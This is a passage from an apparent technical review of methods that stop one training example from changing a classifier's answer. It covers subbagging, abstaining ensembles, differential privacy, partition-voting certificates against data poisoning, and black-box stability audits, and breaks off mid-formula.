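Soloff and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network on the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST. They deleted 500 randomly chosen training images, one at a time, and compared the answers for 10,000 test images before and after each deletion. The subbagged version averaged 1,000 networks, each trained on half the images, and the inflated argmax used $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A test image's instability is the fraction of the 500 deletions after which the new answer contradicted the original one. The table gives the highest instability of any test image.

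| Method | Highest instability | Correct single label | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, argmax | 1.000 | 87.9% | 1.000 |
| One network, inflated argmax | 1.000 | 87.3% | 1.015 |
| Subbagging, argmax | 0.966 | 89.3% | 1.000 |
| Subbagging, inflated argmax | 0.000 | 88.6% | 1.018 |

The inflated argmax barely improved the stability of a single network, because the network's probabilities can change by more than its small margin allows for. Subbagging made predictions for most images much more stable, but for at least one image, 483 of the 500 deletions still changed the label. Similarly, Adrian and colleagues found that choosing the model that won most often across subsamples gave only limited gains in stability.

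With both methods, no deletion contradicted the answer for any test image. If 0.6% of all possible deletions contradicted the answer for a given image, a random sample of 500 deletions would miss them all about 5% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that any one image's instability is below about 0.6%. It can't rule out a few influential training images, because it tried fewer than 1% of the possible deletions.

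The classifier's average set size was 1.018, so it added only about 180 labels across 10,000 images. It still returned the correct label alone more often than the original network did. The extra labels went mostly to hard images. When a set had multiple labels and included the correct one, the top label was correct only 47% of the time. For a rule that always returns the top two labels, the figure was 92%, so the second label was usually unnecessary.

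It is more likely that the original ensemble was an outlier than that 483 of 500 randomly chosen training images each mattered to the same test image. Its probabilities would have happened to fall on one side of a near-tie, and those of almost every other ensemble on the other. A later study of verbal autopsies tested this kind of explanation directly.

### Causes of death

The data for that study came from a project to check how well interviews with relatives can identify a cause of death. *Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy validation study* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2011) describes how teams in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania searched hospital records for deaths with strong evidence of the cause, such as a biopsy for breast cancer. The teams then collected blinded interviews about these deaths, 7,836 of which were of adults.

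Edelhertz and colleagues grouped the adult causes into cancers, cardiovascular disease, external injuries, infectious diseases and everything else. They trained nine classifiers on 6,115 deaths and tested them on 1,726 deaths from Dar es Salaam, which they had kept out of the training data. Each subbagged classifier averaged 500 models trained on half of the data. They measured instability with the overlap score over 500 single deletions. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 for every classifier except InSilicoVA, a statistical model designed for verbal autopsies, for which they used 0.1 because its predictions were so confident.

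| Classifier | Mean instability, original | Mean, subbagging | Maximum, original | Maximum, inflated argmax only | Maximum, subbagging only | Maximum, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.155 | 0.011 | 0.986 | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.022 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.159 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.000 |
| InSilicoVA | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 0.045 |
| Decision tree | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.914 | 0.190 |
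| Naive Bayes | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.980 | 0.182 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.284 | 0.223 | 0.976 | 0.028 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.280 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 0.005 |
| Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.210 | 0.004 | 0.720 | 0.285 |
| Simplified decision tree | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.794 | 0.000 |

The two unstable classifiers were the neural network and gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one after another. On average, deleting one interview had about a 16% chance of changing the cause they assigned to a death. Subbagging cut this chance to about 1% for the network and 0.3% for gradient boosting, but the worst cases remained very unstable until the inflated argmax was added. As with Black and Fredrikson's networks, some of the original instability may have come from disturbing a random training process rather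 than losing that particular interview.

### Why did subbagging make stable classifiers worse?

The other seven classifiers were already stable, and subbagging raised the mean and maximum instability of each. For naive Bayes, which treats the interview answers as independent evidence, the maximum rose from 0.082 to 0.980.

Edelhertz and colleagues traced this to the random choice of subsamples. When they repeated the subbagging of naive Bayes with fresh subsamples and no deletion, the instability was almost the same. Each model in the ensemble is trained without half of the interviews, which is a far bigger change than losing one. The models can therefore disagree with each other, and their average can vary with the choice of subsamples, even if the original classifier is stable. Fixing the subsamples in advance doesn't solve this, because after a deletion the developer must still replace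 every subsample that contained the deleted interview.

More subsamples reduced the noise too slowly to help the worst case. With 2,500 subsamples, the maximum for naive Bayes was 0.985, slightly higher than with 500. To see how this can happen, suppose 48% of all possible models are certain that a death was due to cardiovascular disease, and 52% are certain that it was due to infection.

- An ensemble of 500 models will favor cardiovascular disease nearly one time in five, just by chance. If the original ensemble does so, more than 80% of new ensembles will contradict it.
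- An ensemble of 2,500 models will favor cardiovascular disease only about one time in 50. But if the original ensemble does so, about 98% of new ensembles will contradict it.

A larger ensemble gives fewer people an unlucky answer, but the unlucky answers that remain look even less stable. A few unlucky answers are likely among 1,726 test cases, and the maximum reflects only the worst of them, so the mean better shows whether extra subsamples are helping.

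The same noise affects random forests, a common method that averages many randomized decision trees. Lange, Gültas and colleagues (2025) point out in *optRF* that repeated runs on the same data can lead to different decisions about, for example, which plants to breed. Their software runs a forest ten times at each of several sizes, measures how well the runs agree, and estimates the number of trees beyond which adding ten more would hardly improve agreement. Popular software uses 500 trees by default, but *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* (2026) reports that the recommended number reached 708,000 for one dataset when the aim was for the runs to select the same top-ranked items.

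The inflated argmax removed most of the damage, since the noise mainly affects near-ties. Edelhertz and colleagues conclude that, when combined with the inflated argmax, subbagging can be used on any classifier without losing much stability. Their results also support measuring a classifier's stability before deciding to subbag it. For logistic regression, the inflated argmax alone lowered the maximum from 0.210 to 0.004, but adding subbagging raised it to 0.285. The decision tree and naive Bayes also had lower maximums without subbagging.

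Ideal subbagging would guarantee a $\delta$ of about 0.052 for this dataset. The maximums for logistic regression, naive Bayes and the decision tree were several times higher. The comparison is inexact because the overlap score also penalizes sets that partly agree, but it suggests that the ideal figure is a poor prediction for an ensemble of 500.

### A stricter score

The neural network's measured instability depends heavily on the score used. With both methods, its maximum instability was 0.002 by the shared-label test and 0.022 by the overlap score, but 0.493 by the Jaccard index. Its mean instability by the Jaccard index was 0.012, no better than the 0.011 that subbagging achieved with ordinary argmax.

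With the inflated argmax, a near-tie no longer flips between "cancer" and "infection", but a case near the edge of the margin can flip between "cancer" and "cancer or infection". The Jaccard index counts each such change as half a disagreement. A score of 0.493 would result if 493 of the 500 deletions either added a second label to a single one or removed one of two. Someone who only wants to avoid contradictions can ignore these changes, but they matter to a health ministry that counts every death with two possible causes as unresolved, because one missing interview could move a death in or out of that group.

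### Influence equalization

Subbagging works well for unstable classifiers because it limits the influence of any one training example. An example has no influence on the models whose resamples omit it. Grandvalet (2004) argued in *Bagging Equalizes Influence* that averaging over resamples makes the influence of the training examples more equal.

The four points from the earlier regression example, (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 1.5), show the effect. Of the six possible pairs, the three without (4, 1.5) each give a slope of 1, and the three with it give slopes of 0.41, 0.5 and 0.5. The average slope is 0.735, compared with 0.6 for a single line fitted to all four points.

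| Deleted point | Change in slope, single fit | Change in slope, subbagging |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1.5) | +0.400 | +0.265 |
| Either (2, 2) | −0.076 | −0.098 |
| (1, 1) | −0.017 | −0.069 |

Subbagging reduces the largest influence by a third but increases all the others, so the average size of the change falls only from 0.14 to 0.13. Edelhertz and colleagues found that subbagging equalized influence even in the stable classifiers, but their total influence went up.

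To test whether missing examples cause the effect of bagging, Grandvalet changed the bootstrap samples used to fit a curve. When he counted repeated examples only once, the averaged curve stayed nearly the same. When he gave every missing example a small weight, so that none was completely absent, the averaged curve moved back toward the one fitted without bagging.

This explanation also implies that averaging helps when the most influential examples are errors and reduces accuracy when they are unusually informative. In the earlier example with a single rabies death, half of the subsamples would contain no information about rabies. Averaging is also less effective at reducing the influence of groups of similar examples, because a resample rarely omits the whole group. Two nearly identical outliers are both missing from only about 14% of bootstrap samples, so together they keep about 86%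 of their influence, while a single outlier is missing from about 37% and keeps about 63%.

### Larger changes to the data

Deleting one interview is an arbitrary choice of test, and subbagging can look harmful or helpful depending on how much the training data changes. The decision tree shows this most clearly. Subbagging raised its mean instability from 0.002 to 0.013 under single deletions, but cut it from 0.317 to 0.125 when Edelhertz and colleagues used bootstrap resampling instead. Without subbagging, the tree's answer almost never changed when one interview was deleted, but it changed about a third of the time after resampling. For a developer who expects to retrain on substantially different data, the large gain in stability under resampling outweighs the small loss under single deletions.

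Some stable classifiers did not benefit in this way. As the change in the training data grew, naive Bayes and linear discriminant analysis became about as unstable with subbagging as without it. Edelhertz and colleagues suggest that larger changes remove whole groups of influential examples, which subbagging does little to protect against.

Evidence from chemistry also favors averaging when the changes are large. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small neural networks to predict properties of molecules and materials on nine datasets. Two networks trained on different bootstrap samples differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but disagreed on 8% to 22% of the labels. On the three datasets with the most uneven classes, labels for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as labels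 for the common class.

Averaging five networks trained on different bootstrap samples reduced disagreement by 40% to 54% on every dataset, without lowering accuracy. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample with different seeds had no consistent effect. This difference fits Grandvalet's explanation, because an influential example in the shared sample affects all five networks. The bootstrap result also shows that a developer can make a very unstable classifier noticeably more stable without training thousands of models. Large ensembles are needed mainly to bring instability close to zero.

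Prastalo and Jablonka also trained two networks together on different samples, with a penalty for disagreeing. This took the same amount of computation as averaging two separate networks and typically reduced disagreement by a further 45%, though accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. The penalty strength that suited small networks reduced the accuracy of a large pretrained image model by 26 points, so they had to choose a weaker one.

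### Averaging the Rashomon set

Subbagging creates different models by withholding some data from each, which can make them less accurate. Edelhertz and colleagues tried averaging models from the Rashomon set instead, since those models all fit the full training data nearly as well as the best one. They used software that lists the best small decision trees, kept about 5,000, grouped trees with similar predictions, and took a majority vote of the groups.

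The vote can be stable because each tree in the set is a fixed rule. Deleting data can change whether a tree's loss is low enough for it to stay in the set, but not what the tree predicts. If most trees stay, the vote hardly changes. The method also uses no random subsamples, so repeating it on the same data gives the same answer.

The verbal autopsy data had too many features for this method. The table shows results for home equity loans, COMPAS (a dataset about reoffending), and artificial data designed to have many good but conflicting trees. All results use ordinary argmax.

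| Data and change | Mean: one tree | Mean: subbagging | Mean: Rashomon | Maximum: one tree | Maximum: subbagging | Maximum: Rashomon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, 1,000 of 7,844 examples deleted | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.590 | 0.555 | 0.615 |
| COMPAS, bootstrap | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.620 | 0.570 | 0.690 |
| Artificial, 25 of 204 examples deleted | 0.275 | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.960 | 0.860 | 0.690 |

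Neither subbagging nor the Rashomon vote was consistently better. The Rashomon vote matched subbagging's mean instability on the home equity data and had a lower mean on COMPAS, but on both datasets its worst prediction was less stable than a single tree's. On the artificial data, which should have suited it best, its maximum instability was lower than subbagging's, but its mean was more than twice as high.

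Averaging can't help if the models all make the same predictions, as they nearly did in the earlier example with two records of each borrower's income. The 5,497 trees for the home equity data gave only 347 distinct sets of predictions. But more disagreement among the trees did not reliably make the vote more stable. When a single tree is already stable, voting can even make predictions less stable, because a deletion may push trees near the cutoff into or out of the voting set. Edelhertz and colleagues don't consider the method a general substitute for subbagging, partly because listing every good model is currently practical for few types of model.

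### What it costs

Measuring the stability of a subbagged classifier can take far more computation than training it. Testing single deletions takes little extra computation. If each subsample contains half the training data, about half of the subsamples already omit any given example, and the models trained on them can serve as the ensemble without it. This doesn't work for larger changes, because almost no subsample omits 25 chosen examples, let alone 1,000. Testing 200 altered training sets with 500 subsamples each therefore means training 100,000 models.

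Developers may avoid some of the loss in accuracy by using larger subsamples. The neural network in the cause-of-death study was about as stable with subsamples of 95% of the data as with 50%, even though the theoretical bound for ideal subbagging is 19 times as large at 95%. Nobody has a simple formula for choosing the subsample size or $\varepsilon$, and Edelhertz and colleagues recommend trial and error.

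Subbagging raised the accuracy of the simplified decision tree from 41% to 50% but lowered that of the ordinary tree from 57% to 55%. Adding the inflated argmax always reduced the share of deaths given a single, correct label. For the subbagged neural network, this share fell from 59.0% to 57.0%, with an average of 1.06 labels per death. For gradient boosting, it fell much further, from 56.8% to 50.5%, with an average of 1.16 labels.

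In return, the sets contained the true cause slightly more often, for 61.0% of deaths with the neural network and 61.7% with gradient boosting. The true cause was still missing from the set for almost four deaths in ten, even though deleting an interview almost never produced a contradictory answer.

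## What are the alternatives to returning a set of labels?

A classifier that returns "cancer or infection" leaves the choice to whoever reads the answer. A developer can instead withhold the answer when retrained models disagree, or add enough randomness to training that no single example has much effect. A developer can also train models on separate parts of the data and count how many training examples could be removed without changing the majority vote.

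### Abstaining when models disagree

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, describe a classifier that may decline to answer. It works in four steps:

1. Train several models that differ in something arbitrary, such as the random seed or which single example is missing.
2. Count the votes for the two most popular labels.
3. Calculate how often a split at least this uneven would occur by chance if the two labels were equally popular among all the models that such training could produce.
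4. Return the leading label if that probability is at most $\alpha$. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose ten models vote 9 to 1 to approve a loan, and $\alpha = 0.05$. If the labels were equally popular, a split of 9 to 1 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur 2.1% of the time. This is less than $\alpha$, so the ensemble approves the loan. A vote of 8 to 2 isn't enough, because a split that uneven or more would occur 10.9% of the time. With 20 models, 15 votes are enough. With five models, the ensemble can never return a label, because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25% of the time.

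For any input, the chance that the ensemble returns a label other than the one most such models would give is at most $\alpha$. Two ensembles can return different labels only if at least one of them does this, so the chance that their labels differ is at most $2\alpha$. One ensemble may also return a label when the other abstains. If the ensembles abstain on an average fraction $\beta$ of inputs, the chance that they differ in either way is at most $2(\alpha+\beta)$.

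An ensemble that can abstain usually does so in close cases. If 60% of all possible models would approve an applicant, a ten-model ensemble approves her 4.6% of the time, rejects her 0.2% of the time, and abstains the other 95.2% of the time.

Black and colleagues tested this on seven datasets. Among 24 single networks, each trained with one example left out, at least two disagreed on 26% of German Credit cases and on 3% to 6% of cases in the others. Selective ensembles of ten or more networks never predicted different labels for the same test case. The table shows how often they abstained.

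| Dataset | 10 models, one deletion each | 20 models, one deletion each | 10 models, different seeds | 20 models, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 15.1% | 7.9% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Adult | 3.2% | 1.8% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Seizure | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Warfarin dosing | 1.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Taiwanese credit | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.0% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
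| Colon tissue images | 3.6% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

These are good results for so few models, but the guarantee covers only the random choice of models in the ensemble, not the effect of removing the same person from the data behind all of them. Suppose 95% of seeds lead to approval for an applicant when a stranger's record is in the data, and 5% do when it isn't. About 91% of ten-model ensembles would approve her with his record, and about 91% would reject her without it. This is consistent with the theorem, because each of these ensembles correctly returns the majority prediction among models trained on the same data.

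Training each model with a different example deleted, instead of with a different seed, measures more directly whether one example matters. The share of models that disagree with the original answer then estimates how unstable the prediction is for that input. But the test only checks which label has the majority, so a 15-to-5 vote passes even though it suggests that about a quarter of single deletions would change a single model's answer.

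### How much agreement is enough?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, set a standard for the amount of agreement. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models trained on different samples give a person the same label. If $B_0$ of $B$ models choose one label and $B_1$ choose the other, the estimate is

$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)} .$$

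The estimate runs from about 0.5, for an even split, to 1, and the classifier abstains when it falls below a threshold $\kappa$. With 101 models and $\kappa = 0.75$, the classifier answers only if the vote is at least 87 to 14. The test in a selective ensemble would accept a vote of 61 to 40, because a larger ensemble can identify a small majority with confidence. Adding models to a selective ensemble therefore produces more answers, including some on which nearly 40% of the models disagree with the majority.

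Cooper and colleagues trained their models on bootstrap samples, which change the data far more than deleting one example does. For random forests on COMPAS, the reoffending data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was close to a coin flip. With $\kappa = 0.75$, the classifier would abstain on almost half of all cases.

Many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. On Adult, single forests had an error rate of 17%. The error rate was 8% on the cases that the abstaining ensemble answered and close to 40% on the ones it didn't. When the team averaged groups of forests first and then let the averaged models vote, the votes agreed more and the ensemble abstained less, but the hard cases were no easier to classify, and the error rate on answered cases rose to 14%.

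### Equally valid diagnoses

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough recent test of agreement between models, using five kinds of medical images: abdominal scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each kind, the researchers trained 50 copies of each of four network designs, 1,000 networks in all. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

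Only two of the 1,000 networks were significantly less accurate than the best copy of the same design on the same data. The networks that did best on the validation images often did worse on the test images, so validation accuracy was a poor way to choose among them. But the copies often differed on individual images. Depending on the type of image and the design, the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasounds. Two copies picked at random agreed on between 89% and 99.6% of images.

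Some of these networks were not really "equally valid". The test set had only 156 breast ultrasounds, so for one design an error rate of 21% was statistically indistinguishable from the best copy's 9.6%. Lockfisch and colleagues also ran a more sensitive test that compares networks image by image. By that test, for one design on the abdominal scans, only 12% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best one. Some patients therefore got conflicting predictions because one network was worse, which is a less puzzling problem than an arbitrary choice between equally good networks.

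The team then formed ensembles of two, five and ten networks that returned a label only when every member agreed, and left all other cases for experts. The ensembles were more accurate on the cases they labeled, and larger ones labeled fewer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of data and design, two ensembles of ten agreed more often than two single networks. The exceptions were two designs on the breast ultrasounds. These figures are conservative because a case that the second ensemble leaves unlabeled can't count as agreement.

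Requiring unanimity almost eliminates contradictions between ensembles. With two possible diagnoses, the chance that two independent ten-network ensembles are each unanimous but contradict each other is at most two in a million. But whether a patient gets an automatic answer or waits for a doctor still depends on the random seeds. If 90% of networks would read a scan the same way, only 35% of ensembles would be unanimous about it.

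The cases left for experts were those on which the networks disagreed, and single networks also tended to get these cases wrong. Some errors never reached an expert because every network made the same mistake, especially with the chest X-rays. The study didn't test what doctors would do with the cases they received.

A more accurate network can reduce the number of disputed cases. Replacing a small network with a larger version raised accuracy on the retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed, though some of the disputed images were different.

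### Adding randomness

Differential privacy limits the effect of every training example, including the most influential one. A training algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if adding or removing one example can raise the probability of any outcome from $q$ to at most $e^{\varepsilon}q+\delta$. (Here $\varepsilon$ measures the strength of the privacy guarantee and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Neither is the quantity of the same name in selection stability.) Applied to the outcome "this applicant is approved", the definition gives

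$$p-q \;\le\; (e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,q+\delta \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta ,$$

which is the bound behind Black and Fredrikson's cap of 0.105 on leave-one-out unfairness at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, again with $\delta$ near zero, the bound is 1.72, which says nothing, since no probability can change by more than 1.

The bound is looser than it has to be. The usual definition works in both directions and also limits the probability of rejection. Using all of these limits with $\delta = 0$ gives

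$$|p-q| \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

or 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.46 at $\varepsilon = 1$. So $\varepsilon = 1$ does guarantee something, but not much. One stranger's record could still raise an applicant's chance of approval from 27% to 73%. The protection also weakens as more people leave the data. Removing ten people at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can have as much effect as removing one at $\varepsilon = 1$.

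Even with a very small $\varepsilon$, the noise can determine the answer in any one run. If an algorithm approves an applicant in 70% of runs with the stranger's record and 68% without it, two independent runs, one with the record and one without, disagree 43% of the time. An algorithm that ignores its data and flips a coin is perfectly private, but two independent runs of it disagree half the time.

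Fixing the random seed would make the answer repeatable but would remove the privacy guarantee, which depends on the noise being unpredictable. Averaging many private models makes the answer depend less on chance but weakens the guarantee. By the standard accounting, ten models with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 1.

Differential privacy also rules out some algorithms whose predictions are perfectly stable for everyone they will be applied to. Black and Fredrikson give the example of one-nearest-neighbor on two classes that lie in well-separated circles. If the training set has at least two points from each class, deleting any one point doesn't change the prediction for any point inside the circles. Deletions do move the boundary in the empty space between the circles, and an attacker who probes that space could learn whose data the model contains. Preventing this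 would protect privacy, but it would not make predictions more stable for the people the model is applied to.

### Counting the removals a vote can survive

A certificate guarantees that removing up to a stated number of training examples would not change a particular prediction. Researchers developed certificates to defend against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, but they also cover deletions made without malicious intent.

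*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into $k$ non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the label with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents, so removing one example never moves another to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, which requires fixed seeds and a fixed order of examples.

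Each removal then affects one part, one model and at most one vote. A switched vote takes one from the leader and may give one to the runner-up, so it reduces the margin by at most two. If the leader has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the label survives

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If ties go to the runner-up, one first subtracts 1 from the margin.) Suppose 50 models give "coat" 30 votes, "pullover" 15 and "dress" 5. The certificate is seven removals, since seven switched votes would leave coat ahead by 23 to 22. Adding an example counts the same as removing one, and altering one counts as two changes.

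A certificate of at least one means the input has zero instability, so no one person's training data could have changed the prediction. This method puts each person's data into only one of $k$ models, whereas subbagging with half-size subsamples puts it into half of them.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The last column of the table gives the largest number of removals or insertions for which at least half of the test images were both correctly labeled and certified.

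| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | Not reached |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

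Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger certificates in principle, since $k$ models can never certify more than $k/2$ removals. On harder images, though, the models become so inaccurate that the margins shrink. A certificate for nine removals out of 50,000 is still more than enough for a person who worries about one stranger's data, since that requires certifying only one removal.

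Training takes little compute, because each example goes into a single model. The 50 models for CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. After a deletion request, the developer has to retrain only one of them.

### Where certificates stand now

Later methods use the votes more effectively. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses overlapping parts of the training data, so each example helps train several models. In *Run-Off Election* (2023), Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues add a second round in which every model chooses between the two labels with the most votes.

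Suppose the first round gives coat 20 votes, pullover 18 and dress 12. A plain vote certifies at most one removal. If all the dress models prefer coat to pullover, coat wins the run-off by a much larger margin, 32 to 18. The certificate can't rely on that margin alone, because removals could also eliminate coat in the first round. If the pullover models also prefer coat to dress, the run-off still certifies at least three removals.

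On CIFAR-10, the best run-off method certified correct labels for 61.5% of test images against ten changes to the data, compared with 50.3% for the method with overlapping parts. Against 20 changes, the run-off method certified 47.6% and the overlapping method 19.9%. Both methods required training 1,600 models. The simplest run-off method needs no training beyond that of the original partition. With 250 parts, it took Rezaei and colleagues about three hours, compared with 47 hours for a version with overlapping parts.

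There may be little room for fundamentally better certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $m$ clean examples to get a case right, then a training set of $n$ examples can tolerate only $n/m$ corrupted ones, up to a constant factor. If this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible. The way to improve certificates would then be to find models that learn from fewer examples.

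*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses a pretrained model to classify images from a handful of labeled examples and text descriptions of the classes. On one benchmark, it certified 96% of predictions as correct despite three poisoned examples, 60% more than partition voting. However, the certificate covers poisoning only of the labeled examples, not of the much larger pretraining dataset.

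Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, still regard partition ensembles as the state of the art against general tampering, but question whether they need so many parts. The usual certificate is calculated as if one change could flip any model, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and each takes 40 changed labels to flip. At least three models must flip before the leading class can lose, so the vote survives at least 119 changed labels. The usual certificate would guarantee three at most.

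On CIFAR-10, this approach certified predictions against a median of 219 changed labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had better certificates than any ensemble. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify only against changed labels, not removed examples, and their exact results apply to idealized networks of infinite width.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies an ordinary training procedure directly, and covers removing, adding and slightly altering training data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that bounds obtained by tracking the possible parameters through training can become useless within a few steps, especially with more than two classes.

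Researchers have also applied partition voting beyond images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to networks of connected items, where one item's data may depend on another's. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats each token a language model produces as a classification. The paper also calculates how many of a group of predictions would stay the same under the same set of changes, which is closer to what happens when a company deletes one batch of records.

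### Which one, and who pays?

| Method | What the user receives | What the guarantee covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subbagging with the inflated argmax | One or more labels | For every input, all but a small fraction of single deletions | Tens of thousands of models for a useful guarantee |
| Selective ensemble | One label or none | The luck of which models are in the ensemble | Ten or more models, and unanswered cases |
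| Differential privacy | One label | The effect of any deletion on each label's probability | Noise, which usually lowers accuracy |
| Partition voting | One label and a number of removals | Every deletion up to that number, for that input | Models that each see little data |

For a loan decision, returning both labels is equivalent to abstaining, because "approve or reject" gives the applicant no information. Sets are more useful than abstentions when there are many labels. In Fashion-MNIST, for example, "coat or pullover" rules out eight of the ten labels. Partition voting suits someone who needs assurance about a particular decision, if the vote isn't close. In a close vote it still returns a label, but with a certificate of zero, and a developer could abstain in those cases.

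When a classifier abstains, a person has to decide the case. In a hospital, a doctor does this while the patient waits. If a bank has no staff to review the case, abstaining may amount to a rejection, and only the reason for refusing the applicant has changed. With differential privacy, every case gets a label, but people in close cases get one that depends on noise, and they aren't told this.

Abstention may also affect some groups more than others. On the Adult dataset, Cooper and colleagues' ensemble abstained much more often for men than for women. They argue that this may be better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions, and they rarely saw such gaps in other datasets. Averaging models before the vote made the abstention rates more equal.

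Sokol and colleagues consider making the institution, rather than the individual, bear the consequences when equally good models disagree. Each person receives the most favorable of the models' predictions, much as a defendant gets the benefit of reasonable doubt. No one has to wait for a decision, and no one is denied a loan because of an arbitrary choice of model. But the bank then approves every applicant whom at least one of its models would approve, including people whom nearly all the others would reject. In their experiments this made the overall predictions less accurate, particularly with flexible models. They suggest using only models that fit what is known about how the data arose, so that the models disagree about fewer people.

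## Can an outsider verify that a classifier is stable?

Many stability guarantees depend on knowing how the developer built the classifier, which an outside auditor may not know. Suppose a regulator's auditor can run a bank's training program on any data she likes but can't read the program. Without further assumptions, she can't confirm that the program is stable unless she has many times more data than the bank trains on. But she can measure how often one model's answer for one applicant would change if the training data changed.

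### The auditor's task

Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call this kind of audit a black-box test. The auditor trains the algorithm on a dataset, uses the resulting predictions to design the next dataset, and repeats this as often as she likes. Her data can be real, resampled or invented, and she can set the random seed. She then either certifies the algorithm as stable or doesn't.

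The property she wants to certify concerns a random training set of $n$ examples and a random new input $X$ from the same population. Let $\hat\mu_n$ be the model trained on all $n$ examples and $\hat\mu_{n-1}$ the model trained without the last one, using the same seed. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if

$$\Pr\left\{\left|\hat\mu_n(X)-\hat\mu_{n-1}(X)\right|>\varepsilon\right\}\le\delta .$$

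If the output is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject", and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, then $\delta$ limits the chance that deleting a random past borrower reverses the decision on a random new applicant. This condition is weaker than selection stability because it averages over training sets, applicants and seeds, while selection stability must hold for every training set and every input. Any classifier that returns single labels and has selection stability $\delta$ also meets the averaged condition, so selection stability is at least as hard to certify.

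The test's false-assurance rate, $\alpha$, is its highest probability of certifying an unstable algorithm. Kim and Barber require this limit to hold for every algorithm and population, since the auditor knows nothing about either. The test's power is its probability of certifying a stable algorithm. An auditor who ignores the evidence and certifies 5% of algorithms at random has a false-assurance rate of 5% and a power of 5%, so a useful test needs a power well above $\alpha$.

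### A test that works with enough data

Suppose the bank trains on 1,000 records, and the auditor chooses $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. She could collect 59 separate sets of 1,000 records, train on each set with and without one record, and compare the two decisions for one new applicant per set. She can certify the algorithm if she sees no reversals. If deletions reversed more than 5% of decisions, the chance of seeing none in 59 tries would be less than $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$, which is below $\alpha$.

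A perfectly stable algorithm always passes this test, but one with a true reversal rate of 1%, well within the limit, passes only about 55% of the time. The test also needs 59,000 records, and the bank may have only 1,000. If she split those into 59 parts, she would learn only about models that nobody plans to use, each trained on 16 or 17 records. With the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, she could test how stable the algorithm is when it trains on 1,000 images, but not when it trains on all of them.

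### Why a cleverer test doesn't help

This test uses each record only once, so one might expect to do better by resampling the same records thousands of times. Kim and Barber proved that this can't help much. If the true reversal rate is $\delta^*$, the power of any valid black-box test is at most

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{\kappa},$$

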